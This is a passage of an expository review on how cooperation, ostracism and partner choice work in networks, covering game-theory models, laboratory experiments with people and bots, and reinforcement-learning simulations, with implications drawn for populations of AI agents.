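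Agents that always defect are a harder problem than agents that err. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) report that a small fraction of agents with fixed behaviour destabilises the mechanisms proposed in earlier work. Wolitzky describes an especially strong version of this result. Suppose each member of an anonymous population has a small fixed probability of being a permanent defector. If the population is large enough, average earnings are then close to those of universal defection, however patient the other agents are. This is because one more permanent defector barely changes how a large population behaves. Any ordinary agent could therefore act like one without noticeable consequences, so cooperating can't earn much more than defecting.

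Recognising partners doesn't solve this by itself, because if each pair meets too rarely, an agent can't learn enough about the others in time to reward or punish them. Wolitzky describes two solutions. When each pair meets often, agents can ignore third parties and use grim trigger separately in each relationship. When pairs meet rarely, they can gossip, with each agent telling its current partner what it thinks of everyone else. Both solutions depend on lasting identities, which contagious punishment was designed to work without.

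### Favours, triangles and supported links

*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) models linked agents who can do each other favours. In each period, a given agent needs a favour from a given partner with probability *p*. Doing the favour lowers the giver's utility by *c* and raises the receiver's by *v*. Everyone sees whether the partner does the favour. If the partner refuses, the link between the two ends permanently.

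A link earns each side *p*(*v* − *c*) per period on average, so its future is worth δ*p*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − δ). An agent that would lose *m* links by refusing does the favour if

*c* ≤ *m* · δ*p*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, *p* = 0.02, *v* = 3 and *c* = 1, the future of a link is worth 0.95 × 0.02 × 2/0.05 = 0.76. That is less than the cost of a favour, so two agents with no other links would not help each other. Two links are worth 1.52, so an agent does the favour if it would lose at least two links by refusing, and *m* is 2.

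The strongest threat against an agent that refuses a favour is that everyone will cut it off. With this threat, any network in which each agent has at least two links could last, including one in which seven agents are all linked to one another by 21 links. But the refusing agent's other partners still profit from their links with it, so they would be tempted to keep them. Jackson and colleagues therefore count only the links that would be lost anyway because they can no longer support favours once the first link is gone. Economists call a network "renegotiation-proof" if these losses alone are enough to deter a refusal.

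Seven agents in a ring pass this test, but a single refusal ends all seven links. If one agent refuses its neighbour a favour, the link between them ends and each has one link left. Keeping one link isn't enough reason to do a favour, so those links end too, which leaves the next two agents with one link each, and so on around the ring. The agent that refused loses two links, which is enough to deter it, but the five agents that were not involved also lose both of their links.

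The seven agents, A to G, can instead form three triangles, ABC, CDE and EFG, with nine links in total. C and E each belong to two triangles. If A refuses B a favour, the link AB ends. A and B are then each linked only to C, and those two links fail as well. C keeps its links with D and E, which support each other as before. Only three of the nine links end, but A still loses two, the number needed to deter it from refusing. If C refuses A or B a favour, the same three links end, so C also loses two links and keeps its links with D and E.

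A link is "supported" if the two agents have a partner in common. All nine links in the triangles are supported, and none of the seven in the ring is. Jackson and colleagues require that a network be renegotiation-proof and that only the two agents involved in a refusal and their common partners lose links because of it. They found that in symmetric settings such a network must be a "social quilt", in which small groups are joined in a tree-like pattern and the members of each group are all linked to each other. Each member needs *m* links within its group, so each group has *m* + 1 members and is a triangle when *m* is 2.

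Limiting the damage requires agents to give up some links. The quilt has nine of the 21 possible links among seven agents, and each missing link would have given each of the two agents 0.04 points per period. The gap grows with the number of agents, since *n* agents all linked to one another have *n*/3 times as many links as *n* agents in a quilt of triangles.

A quilt also protects less against an agent disappearing than against one refusing a favour. If C shuts down, its four links disappear immediately, and the links AB and DE then fail because they have lost their support, so losing one agent removes six of the nine links. If all three triangles shared the same agent, its shutdown would dissolve all nine. An operator who built a population this way would have to give the shared agents a backup.

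Jackson and colleagues compared their prediction with survey data on who exchanges favours in Indian villages, and found that most links were supported. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because people also meet through mutual friends. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, newcomers link with their role model's neighbours, which creates many supported links for reasons unrelated to punishment. The survey recorded which links existed, not what happened when one ended, so it can't show whether triangles keep the loss of one link from spreading to others.

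A study of lending that Wolitzky reviews comes closer to testing whether links work as a deterrent. Karlan and colleagues modelled each relationship as having a value that a borrower would lose by failing to repay. Suppose Ana wants a loan from Ben. Her relationship with Ben is worth 2, hers with Carla is worth 3, and Carla's with Ben is worth 1. If Ana didn't repay, Carla would lose at most 1 by siding with her, so Ana could keep Carla's friendship by compensating her with that amount. Ana can therefore credibly promise to repay at most 2 + 1 = 3, because the path through Carla adds only the value of its weaker link. In survey data from two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, the weakest link on a path largely determined how much the path mattered for borrowing.

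Theory gives another reason to favour tight groups. Wolitzky also describes an earlier model by Ali and Miller in which agents can have only a limited number of partners and use contagious punishment. These agents do best in groups where everyone is linked to everyone else, because news of a defection quickly reaches the defector's other partners. But such groups have no links with one another, so a population made up of them is already fragmented, whereas in a quilt, shared agents connect the groups.

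All these multilateral threats work partly because opportunities to cheat come one at a time. An agent that refuses one favour saves *c* and risks several links. If all its partners needed favours at once, it could refuse them all, and its gain would grow in proportion to its loss. Wolitzky traces this argument to Bernheim and Whinston, who showed that companies competing in several identical markets find it no easier to collude than companies competing in one, as long as everyone sees everything. Simultaneous cheating is a serious concern with AI agents, because a program can defect on all its partners in the same second.

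The model also assumes that two agents can never repair a link after a refusal, although they can renegotiate everything else. According to Wolitzky, renegotiation rules out far fewer networks in a later model by Ali, Miller and Yang that drops this assumption. Triangles are one way to contain the damage, but the claim that agents must use them depends on this debatable assumption.

### When members leave because others have left

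Members of a network may also leave without a quarrel, because too few of their partners remain. Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this in *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*. Staying takes effort, and each member benefits in proportion to the number of its partners who stay. For example, if the effort is equivalent to 1.5 units of benefit and each remaining partner provides 1 unit, a member needs two partners. In general, a member stays as long as at least *k* of its partners do.

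We can find out who remains by removing every member with fewer than *k* partners, then everyone who has fewer than *k* as a result, and repeating this until everyone remaining has at least *k*. These members are the *k*-core, the largest group in which everyone has at least *k* partners inside the group. The sports club in the first section unravelled because its members had different requirements, whereas here everyone has the same requirement and the outcome depends on who is linked to whom.

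With *k* = 2, the ring of seven is stable as long as everyone stays. If one member leaves for some outside reason, its two neighbours are left with one partner each, so they leave too, then their neighbours do, and so on until nobody is left. The sequence is the same as in the favour model, but here nobody has broken a promise, so a threat of punishment would not help.

Bhawalkar and colleagues proposed "anchors", members who stay whatever happens, perhaps because someone pays them to. If the ring's members are numbered 1 to 7 in order and member 7 leaves, members 1 and 6 each have only one partner left. If both are anchors, they stay anyway, so 2, 3, 4 and 5 keep two partners each and five of the seven links survive. With only one anchor, the departures would reach it from both sides and leave it with no partners.

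The number of links that survive depends on where the anchors are. If they are members 3 and 5, the departure of member 7 leads 1, 2 and 6 to leave as well, and only member 4, who sits between the anchors, stays with them. An operator who doesn't know who will leave first should spread the two anchors out. Anchors at 1 and 4 preserve three or four of the ring's links, whichever other member leaves first, while anchors at 1 and 2 preserve only the link between them.

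Seven members are few enough to check every pair, but finding the best anchors in a large network is much harder. Chitnis et al. proved in *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* that this problem is NP-hard for every *k* of three or more, even in networks that can be drawn without links crossing, so there is probably no method that always finds the best choice quickly. Later work has therefore looked for faster practical methods, such as the algorithm that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present in *OLAK*.

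Unlike the operator of a human network, the operator of an agent population can run the anchors itself, as agents that never leave. These anchors would be of little use in a common-cause loss if they depended on the same AI model or server as the other agents. The theoretical model also treats every partner as equally valuable, so a member whose only interesting partners had left would be content with two uninteresting anchors, which is implausible.

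The best-known collapse of this type is that of Friendster, an early social network for people that lost its users and closed in 2011. It later reopened as a gaming site without its old profile data. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia et al., 2013) analysed Friendster, the blogging network LiveJournal, and partial data from Facebook, Orkut and Myspace. It defines social resilience as a community's ability to withstand outside stresses, and tracks how Friendster's resilience changed until the network collapsed completely. According to the survey *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), the paper examined cascades of departing users and proposed a measure of when joining a network is worthwhile for a user.

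Friendster shows that a very large network of human links can vanish within a few years. It is harder to establish how much of the decline was a cascade, because membership would fall in the same way whether users left because their friends had gone or left separately for a more attractive site. The survey also mentions Kwak and colleagues, who found that Twitter users frequently unfollow one another, so a network can routinely lose many links without unravelling.

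### Ostracism and the silence of victims

Ostracism is more precise than contagious punishment because innocent agents keep cooperating with one another. But it only works if they know who defected, and often only the victim can tell them. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) asked whether victims would want to identify the defector.

The main example has three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, each linked to the other two. Each pair meets at random times, on average λ times a day, with the day chosen as the unit only for illustration. At a meeting, each partner chooses an effort *a*, which costs it *a*² and gives the other *a* + *a*². If both make the same effort, each gains *a*. If one shirks by making no effort while the other works, the shirker gains *a* + *a*². The temptation to shirk is therefore *a*², which grows faster with effort than the benefit of working together. Agents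 discount the future at a rate *r* per day. In this example, λ is 1 and *r* is 0.1.

Suppose first that only the victim punishes. An agent that shirks gains *a*² and loses all future cooperation with that partner, which is worth λ*a*/*r* = 10*a*. This loss deters shirking as long as *a*² is no more than 10*a*, so the highest effort the pair can sustain is 10. Ali and Miller call this bilateral enforcement.

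Next, suppose that everyone is forced to report truthfully and that the group ostracises offenders for ever. If Ann cheats Bob, she now loses two relationships, together worth 20*a*, so all three can sustain an effort of 20, which doubles the level of cooperation.

But suppose Bob can choose what to tell. Ann has cheated him, and he now meets Carol, who doesn't know. The group has been working at an effort of, say, 13. If Bob tells the truth, he and Carol will ostracise Ann permanently and have only each other as partners. They can then sustain an effort of just 10, so Bob can expect 10 points today and 100 from his future with Carol, 110 in all. If he says nothing, Carol works at 13, and he can shirk and collect 13 + 13² = 182 points at once. This is more than he would get by telling the truth, even though he loses Carol as a partner when she finds out.

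Bob does better by staying silent whenever effort is above 10. At exactly 10, shirking gives him 10 + 10² = 110, the same as telling the truth. So it is in Bob's interest to report truthfully only when the group is working no harder than it could have worked without truthful reports. Ali and Miller prove in general that permanent ostracism never gives anyone a higher payoff than bilateral enforcement.

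Bob has no goodwill towards Ann and is willing to punish her. His behaviour changes because he used to have two relationships to lose, and the threat of losing Ann's cooperation helped to keep him honest with Carol. Once Ann is out for good, that threat is gone, and Bob's link with Carol is weaker. Carol would be more careful if she knew, so Bob has a reason not to tell her.

In Ali and Miller's temporary ostracism, the group readmits each offender after a separate random delay. This forgiveness restores the threat that deters cheating, because an innocent agent can expect to cooperate again with partners who are currently excluded. If it cheated in the meantime, it would have to wait for its own readmission.

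A rough calculation with a fourth agent, Dan, illustrates this. Suppose everyone works at an effort of 10, Ann and Dan have both cheated Bob, and each clock takes 50 days to ring on average. If Bob tells Carol the truth, he can expect the 110 points from her as before, plus about 33 from Ann and Dan once they return. If he stays silent and cheats Carol, he gets 110 immediately. Assuming word reaches the others before they return, he can then expect only about 26 more, because he has to wait for his own clock to ring and, with Ann and Dan, for theirs as well. Honesty therefore earns him about 143 points and cheating about 136, which leaves room to raise the effort to about 10.7.

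The clocks have to be separate because, if a single amnesty readmitted everyone at once, Bob could cheat Carol and return on the same day as Ann and Dan, and the same calculation gives him 160 points for cheating. Ali and Miller likewise find that their scheme doesn't improve on bilateral enforcement if everyone is forgiven together. Ellison's anonymous agents, however, need a common amnesty because they can't tell who is guilty and are willing to cooperate only if all the others do. A platform would therefore have to know whether its agents can identify one another before choosing a forgiveness rule.

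Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism beats permanent ostracism if *r* is less than 2λ(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of agents. This requires at least four agents, and four are enough when λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1. For three agents, they construct a different scheme, in which an offender earns readmission by working while an innocent partner shirks. This scheme supports more cooperation, but they could not extend it to larger groups, where not all members know who is guilty. The calculation above suggests that the gains from forgiveness alone may be modest in small groups, and Ali and Miller also describe the improvement from choosing the best rate of forgiveness as modest.

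The results depend on what agents can say and prove. In the model, agents can omit information from their reports but can't invent or alter it. Letting them lie would not improve permanent ostracism, since it would give them more ways to cheat. Rewards for reporting could help in some settings, but would not raise an agent's payoff in a symmetric relationship above the best it could get from bilateral enforcement. The model also lets partners adjust their effort to the circumstances, which agents whose tasks come in one fixed size could not do.

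The most important assumption for AI agents is that outsiders don't know when two agents have met. If meeting times were public, Carol would know that Bob had dealt with Ann and could treat a missing report as a sign of trouble. Bob would then have to reveal what happened, and permanent ostracism would work after all. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign a time-stamped notice before each meeting and send it to a public register, which would be easy for software agents. The register helps only if the agents can also prove what took place. If they can prove only the time, Ann and Bob will both prefer to say that everything went well.

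## Experiments in which people choose their partners

Experimenters have had people play social dilemmas for small sums of money to see how they treat their links, because real people neither copy the most successful member by a fixed rule nor work out the best response to every threat. Usually, about twenty strangers meet online, each linked to a few of the others. In every round, each player decides whether to pay a sum for each neighbour so that the neighbours receive a larger one. The players then learn what their neighbours did, and some of them may make or cut a link. A player usually has to treat all neighbours alike, so cutting the link is the only way to punish a neighbour who didn't pay without hurting anyone else.

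### Freedom to leave

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) compared four versions of this game in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when the experimenters shuffled it at random after every round, and when players could change their links only rarely. It stayed high when they could change links often. Players mostly cut links with defectors and made new ones with cooperators. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), selfish players often ended up isolated, but players who had refused to contribute were twice as eager to cooperate after a group had excluded them. This supports forgiving excluded players, since some would have been better partners the second time.

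Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when players could break links. Their players had a separate game with each partner, so being able to break links can increase cooperation even when players are free to treat each partner differently.

Players who can leave their partners usually also know something about others' past conduct, so either the ability to leave or the information could explain why they cooperate. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, separated the two in an experiment with 2,675 people by varying how much players knew about one another's past and whether links could change. Reputation influenced whom people chose, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether they could change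 their links. If this holds for AI agents, a reputation system will do little to increase cooperation among agents that have no alternative partners.

Information mattered more in the experiment described in PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*. Cooperation was almost twice as high when players could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only their neighbours'. When players could also see who was linked to whom, the cooperators formed their own community and left the others out. So a platform that publishes its members' past actions and links may get both more cooperation and a more divided network.

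Whether people can choose which partner to leave also seems to matter. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let players move on a grid and play with whoever was nearby. This had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating being cheated. A likely explanation is that a player who moves changes several neighbours at once, both good and bad.

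### Why people keep links with defectors

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave players more control over their links than Rand and colleagues did. In each of 94 games, 24 people played 12 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. Depending on the game, players could make up to one, three or five changes to their links after every one, three or six rounds, and they chose the partners themselves. Either player could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one.

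In fixed networks, cooperation declined steadily. When players could change links every round or every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until the last few rounds, when it fell as low as in the fixed networks. Even one change every three rounds had a clear effect. Wang and colleagues found no minimum speed below which changing partners was useless, although some theorists had predicted one and the results of Rand and colleagues had seemed to support that prediction.

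Only 10% of the changes players made to their links were cuts. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors, and rarely cut those links later. In the games with the most changes, almost everyone had a link with everyone else by the fourth round. The payoffs explain much of this. A player with one change to make could gain 4 points a round by adding a cooperator, but save only 1 by cutting off a defector. Yet even when there was hardly anyone left to add, cooperators who met a few defectors in the later rounds kept the links and started defecting themselves. Their neighbours then did the same, so defection spread while hardly any links broke.

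Wang and colleagues then changed two payoffs. A cooperator now lost 5 points against a defector, and two defectors lost 1 point each. Cutting off a defector was therefore worth more than adding a cooperator, and defectors had no reason to keep links with one another. The share of cuts rose to 22%. In seven of the nine games where players could change their links, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the twelve rounds.

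But when defection finally spread in these games, players cut links as fast as the rules allowed. This was the closest any of these experiments came to a mass loss of links, and it happened under the payoffs that had sustained cooperation best. The new payoffs made a link worth having only while at least one side cooperated, whereas under the original payoffs a link still earned each of two defectors a point, so the network outlasted cooperation.

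A designer who charges for links may face the same trade-off. Suppose each link in the original game took 2 points a round from each party. Cutting off a defector would then save 3 points, adding a cooperator would gain only 2, and two linked defectors would lose 1 point each. The fee would reproduce both conditions that made players willing to leave. By this arithmetic, the link fee that rescued cooperation in Akçay's model could also make links disappear faster once cooperation failed.

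These players were also unusually experienced. Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the games, so each played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience, but people new to the game might take longer to learn whom to avoid.

### When links change too fast

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) recruited 1,529 people and let each play only once. They ran 90 sessions of 15 rounds, with an average of 17 players. After each round, the software randomly selected a fixed percentage of all pairs of players. One randomly chosen member of each selected pair then decided alone whether to cut the link between them or, if there was none, to form one. The percentage, called the rewiring rate, took nine values from 0% (a fixed network, for comparison)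 to 100%.

About 65% of players cooperated at the start, whatever the rewiring rate. Cooperation then held roughly steady at a rate of 70%, but declined at 0%, 30% and 100%. Shirado and colleagues attach little importance to the exact rate at which cooperation peaks. They emphasize that cooperation suffers when links change too slowly or too fast.

At low rates, players had few chances to gain links, so they accepted almost anyone. Cooperators gradually became surrounded by defectors and stopped cooperating. At very high rates, defectors kept coming back. If every pair comes up for a decision in every round, a defector who has just been cut off by a cooperator has an even chance of being the one who decides next time, and can then restore the link. Some players defected whatever their neighbours did, even after losing links. Cooperators who could not get rid of them eventually defected too.

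The same data show why lost cooperation is hard to restore. A cooperator had an even chance of switching to defection when about 42% of its neighbours were cooperating, whereas a defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when about 86% were. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) found that when links could change, selfishness still spread between neighbours but cooperation did not. Both results agree with the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, in which a population loses cooperation more easily than it regains it.

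At every rewiring rate above zero, the number of links rose until players had 60% to 70% of all possible links, including in the sessions where cooperation declined.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, players who could make 23 changes to their links each round cooperated about as much as those who could make five. The most likely reason this differs from Shirado and colleagues' result is that new links required mutual consent, so a defector whom a cooperator had cut off could not come back uninvited. Shirado and colleagues also suggest that mutual consent would have changed their results. For agents that can contact one another thousands of times an hour, a consent rule like that of the Pilot Protocol looks like a better safeguard than a limit on how quickly agents can cut links.

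### Bots that suggest which links to cut

If people are slow to leave defectors, someone else could prompt them. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used bots for this, simple programs that joined the game as players. The 1,024 human subjects, in 64 groups of 16, played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, 5% of the human pairs, six on average, could change their link, and one person in each pair decided whether to do so.

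In the main experiment, most groups also had 16 bots, each with a link to one human player. The bots used only local knowledge and could not change anyone's links by themselves. They could only offer their human neighbour an extra chance to make or cut a link, which the neighbour was free to decline. Shirado and Christakis tested three rules for these offers:

- Under the random rule, the bot offered a change involving another player picked at random.
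- Under the "engaged" rule, it offered a new link with someone who had just cooperated.
- Under the "disengaged" rule, it offered to cut an existing link with someone who had just defected.

The bots made these offers to cooperators and defectors alike, and always cooperated themselves. Each condition had eight groups.

| Condition | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
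| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Bots, random offers | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Bots, new links with cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Bots, cuts from defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that introduced people to cooperators did not increase cooperation, because they also made these introductions to defectors, who gained new people to exploit. Bots that offered to cut people's links with defectors did increase it. Cooperators then made up a larger share of players' connections, which made players more likely to cooperate, even if they had been defecting.

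In two further conditions, the bots made no offers and could influence people only through their own behaviour. Some always cooperated. Others played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying whatever their human neighbour had done in the previous round. Neither kind stopped the decline. The comparison slightly favours the bots that made offers, because they also gave people more chances to change links. The random offers are a fairer comparison, since they added just as many chances. Random offers were enough to stop the decline, and aiming the offers at defectors raised final cooperation by another 11 percentage points. The successful groups also started below the average of 68.2%, so part of their rise may be a return to the average, but they finished well above it.

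The successful bots worked by breaking links, and the network became sparser at first. After a few rounds, players began adding links again, and by the last round the network was as dense as in the groups without bots. Shirado and Christakis measured the network's density but did not follow individual links, so the new links may well have joined different people. This is still a rare observation of a population that lost links, recovered its density and ended up more cooperative.

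A second experiment used a single bot with five links in each of eight groups. If one of its neighbours had defected, the bot cut that link and formed one with a cooperator. If the neighbour had cooperated but had a link with a defector, the bot offered to cut the link between them. If the neighbour and all of the neighbour's own neighbours had cooperated, the bot offered an introduction to another cooperator. Cooperation was again much higher than in groups without a bot. By the end, more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions. Introductions had failed when bots made them to everyone from the start, so they seem to work better after cooperators have been separated from defectors.

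People responded just as well to the "disengaged" bots when they knew which players were bots and which offers the bots had made. Shirado and Christakis did not test how accurate the bots' information has to be. This is a serious gap for using the method among AI agents, because a bot that mistook honest failures for defection would persuade people to drop good partners.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) describes the result as a "social planner" that recommends which connections to make or break. Such a planner can learn policies that nobody would have thought to write down, but its operator may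 not know why it recommends breaking a particular link. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) addresses this problem for a planner that hands out resources in a simulation. After training, the researchers reduced its policy to readable rules based on resources and on how many links a member has.

A central planner can also cause a mass loss of links itself, because one mistake in a program that advises a whole population can cut many good links at once. Shirado and Christakis's bots carry less of this risk because each makes one suggestion at a time to one person, who can refuse. But sixteen bots running the same faulty code would still make the same mistake.

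### Choosing between human and AI partners

The bots in these experiments mostly acted as go-betweens, but Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, had bots compete with people to be chosen as partners. The bots ran on a large language model, and candidates exchanged messages with the person choosing before the decision. When nobody knew who was a bot, the bots were more trustworthy than the humans and wrote in a recognisably different way, but people did not choose them more often. People credited the human candidates with the bots' good behaviour.

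Disclosing which partners were AI put people off the bots at first, but it also let them learn how each kind of partner behaved, and over repeated rounds they came to prefer the bots. A trustworthy AI therefore gains from disclosure if the relationship lasts long enough for people to learn how it behaves. The result is less reassuring for the population as a whole, because people who move their links from many different humans to bots that run on one model all come to depend on that model, even if each of them has a better partner.

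Earlier research was more pessimistic. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* reports a trade-off between transparency and cooperation in a game played by fixed pairs. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 6 percentage points more with partners described as human than with those described as AI. People could not choose between a human and an AI partner in either case, so they had less opportunity to act on what they learned.

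A label can also hurt someone who has no chance to disprove it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in groups of three. Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal that left out the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned about 18% less than those labelled human. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. About 71% of the difference in earnings came from worse terms in the deals that included them.

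The gap did not clearly change over ten rounds with the same partners, whereas the people studied by Jiang and colleagues changed their minds. This is probably because the "AI" players in the bargaining game were people and behaved like people, so the other players learned nothing that would make them prefer these partners. The bots that won people over were in fact better partners. The games also differ, because a generous partner is worth more in a game where trust creates a gain than in one where players divide a fixed number of points.

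Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. The gap was almost the same size, so people who send an AI to deal for them might get worse terms than they would in person. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know that an AI is making someone's decisions, but behave normally when they are unsure. This gives users a motive to hide their agents. If many users did so and their partners later found out, many links could end at once, though no experiment has tested this.

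The penalty isn't universal. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found that when players saw only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behavior mattered and the label did not predict cooperation. But good results alone may not be enough to keep a partner. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), people's preferences among AI partners in a game depended on how warm and competent the AI seemed, as well as on how well it played.

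Links with an AI may also survive bad experiences better than links with people. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had participants decide repeatedly how much to invest with a partner who might not pay them back. Participants trusted human and AI partners equally at first, but later invested more with the AI and were more willing to try again after a loss. This tolerance would protect a link from an occasional error, but it would also make people slow to leave an AI that had begun to exploit them.

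### From half an hour to lasting links

Sessions with bots lasted 24 minutes on average, and sessions with different rewiring rates lasted about an hour and a half. Human relationships outside the laboratory change far more slowly. *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality* cites an estimate that about 20% of American adults' close friendships turn over in four years. A rewiring rate of 70% per round therefore does not usefully correspond to any rate in human life. It may be closer to how AI agents interact, since they can meet as strangers, check each other's records and change partners within seconds.

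The larger difference is that links in these games have no history. A new partner who cooperates is as valuable as an old one who does, so a player who leaves gives up only the use of one change. In a lasting relationship, the two parties have learned each other's needs and habits, and a new partner would have to learn them from the beginning. People with such links are probably slower to leave than players in a game, and lose more when they do. The quick recovery of density in the groups with bots is therefore weak evidence that a population would recover quickly from losing established links.

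Field evidence also suggests that people sustain cooperation only partly by choosing good partners. Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, studied the Hadza of Tanzania, who often move between camps. The best predictor of how much a person cooperated was how much their current campmates cooperated. This doesn't fit models in which each person's willingness to cooperate is fixed and cooperators seek one another out, leaving selfish people behind. If AI agents adapt to those around them in the same way, moving a defector into a cooperative group might sometimes work better than isolating it.

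Shirado and colleagues did not tell players how many rounds there would be, because people tend to defect when they know the end is near. In the games of Wang and colleagues, cooperation fell sharply as the end approached, and with the harsher payoffs players also cut their links. An operator who announces a closing date for a platform may create a similar last round. Agents that reason as these players did could start to defect and cut links before that date. Before announcing it, the operator should therefore settle outstanding obligations, while agents still have a reason to honour them, or move the relationships elsewhere.

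## Simulations of agents that learn whom to leave

Players in laboratory games arrive with a lifetime's practice in cooperating and in dropping bad partners. Software agents that start with neither habit let researchers watch both develop, and see which comes first. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, often in a form known as Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, or Q-value, of the total reward it can expect from each action in each situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. After each action, it adjusts the estimate:

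new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best next *Q* − old *Q*).

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the weight given to future rewards, and "best next *Q*" is the highest estimate in the agent's new situation.

Two agents that learn independently in a prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting on each other. Defection earns more immediately, whatever the partner does, so its estimated value rises first, but the partner gradually learns to defect too. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) point out in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* that part of an action's real return comes from what the other agents learn from it, which is hard to capture in an agent's own record of actions and rewards.

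### Two agents and one link

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a population of two agents. In each round, the agents are linked only if both choose to connect. Linked agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 0. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Without a link, both earn 0. Each agent has one neural network that decides whether to connect and another that decides whether to cooperate. The researchers trained each pair for 200,000 episodes of ten rounds, with 15 pairs per condition.

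They varied how often the agents could change the link, and in some conditions they fixed part of one agent's behaviour:

| One agent's fixed behaviour | Link never changes | Can change every second round | Can change every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
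| Plays tit-for-tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation in most runs, but slower | Rapid, lasting cooperation |
| Cuts off defectors | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |

The agent that always cooperated learned ostracism when it could change the link every round. By the end of training, it chose to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 39.9% of the time after a defection. It couldn't defect in return, so cutting the link was its only protection. A tit-for-tat agent can defect in return, and it tried to connect more than 80% of the time whatever its partner had done. Agents with no fixed behaviour stopped cooperating, but they also chose to connect more than 80% of the time because two defectors can't exploit each other, so their links usually survived.

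The worst result for the link came when the constant cooperator could change it only every second round. The agent then chose to connect 32.7% of the time with a partner that had cooperated and 28.5% of the time with one that had defected, so it had learned to stay away almost regardless of what its partner had done.

Two further tests support the paper's main conclusion, that ostracism grows out of cooperation and then reinforces it. In one, Ueshima and colleagues made the agents connect at random instead of learning when to connect. Cooperation almost disappeared, even with a tit-for-tat partner. The test is a little biased toward this result, because random choices link the agents only about a quarter of the time and the study counted cooperation only between linked agents.

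In the other test, shown in the last row of the table, one agent always cut off a defector but was free to learn whether to cooperate. Both agents learned to defect. This may be because a link between two defectors is worth 0, the same as no link, so being cut off is a threat only if the other agent cooperates at least some of the time.

An agent that leaves its partner in this experiment has nobody else to go to, which matters a great deal to the result. A designer might otherwise conclude that agents should learn to cooperate before they get the power to cut links.

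### Learning to leave before learning to cooperate

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, trained 20 agents in pairs, using the payoffs in the first section's table. Before each round, either partner could end the pairing, and the software then matched the separated agents at random. Each agent observed only its current partner's last move.

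The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes. By episode 3,000, many had learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, a rule called Out-for-Tat, although most of them still defected themselves. Mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection only around episode 20,000. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, most of them either unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat. The share that left their partners in a given round had fallen to about 20%, and constant defectors made most of the decisions to leave.

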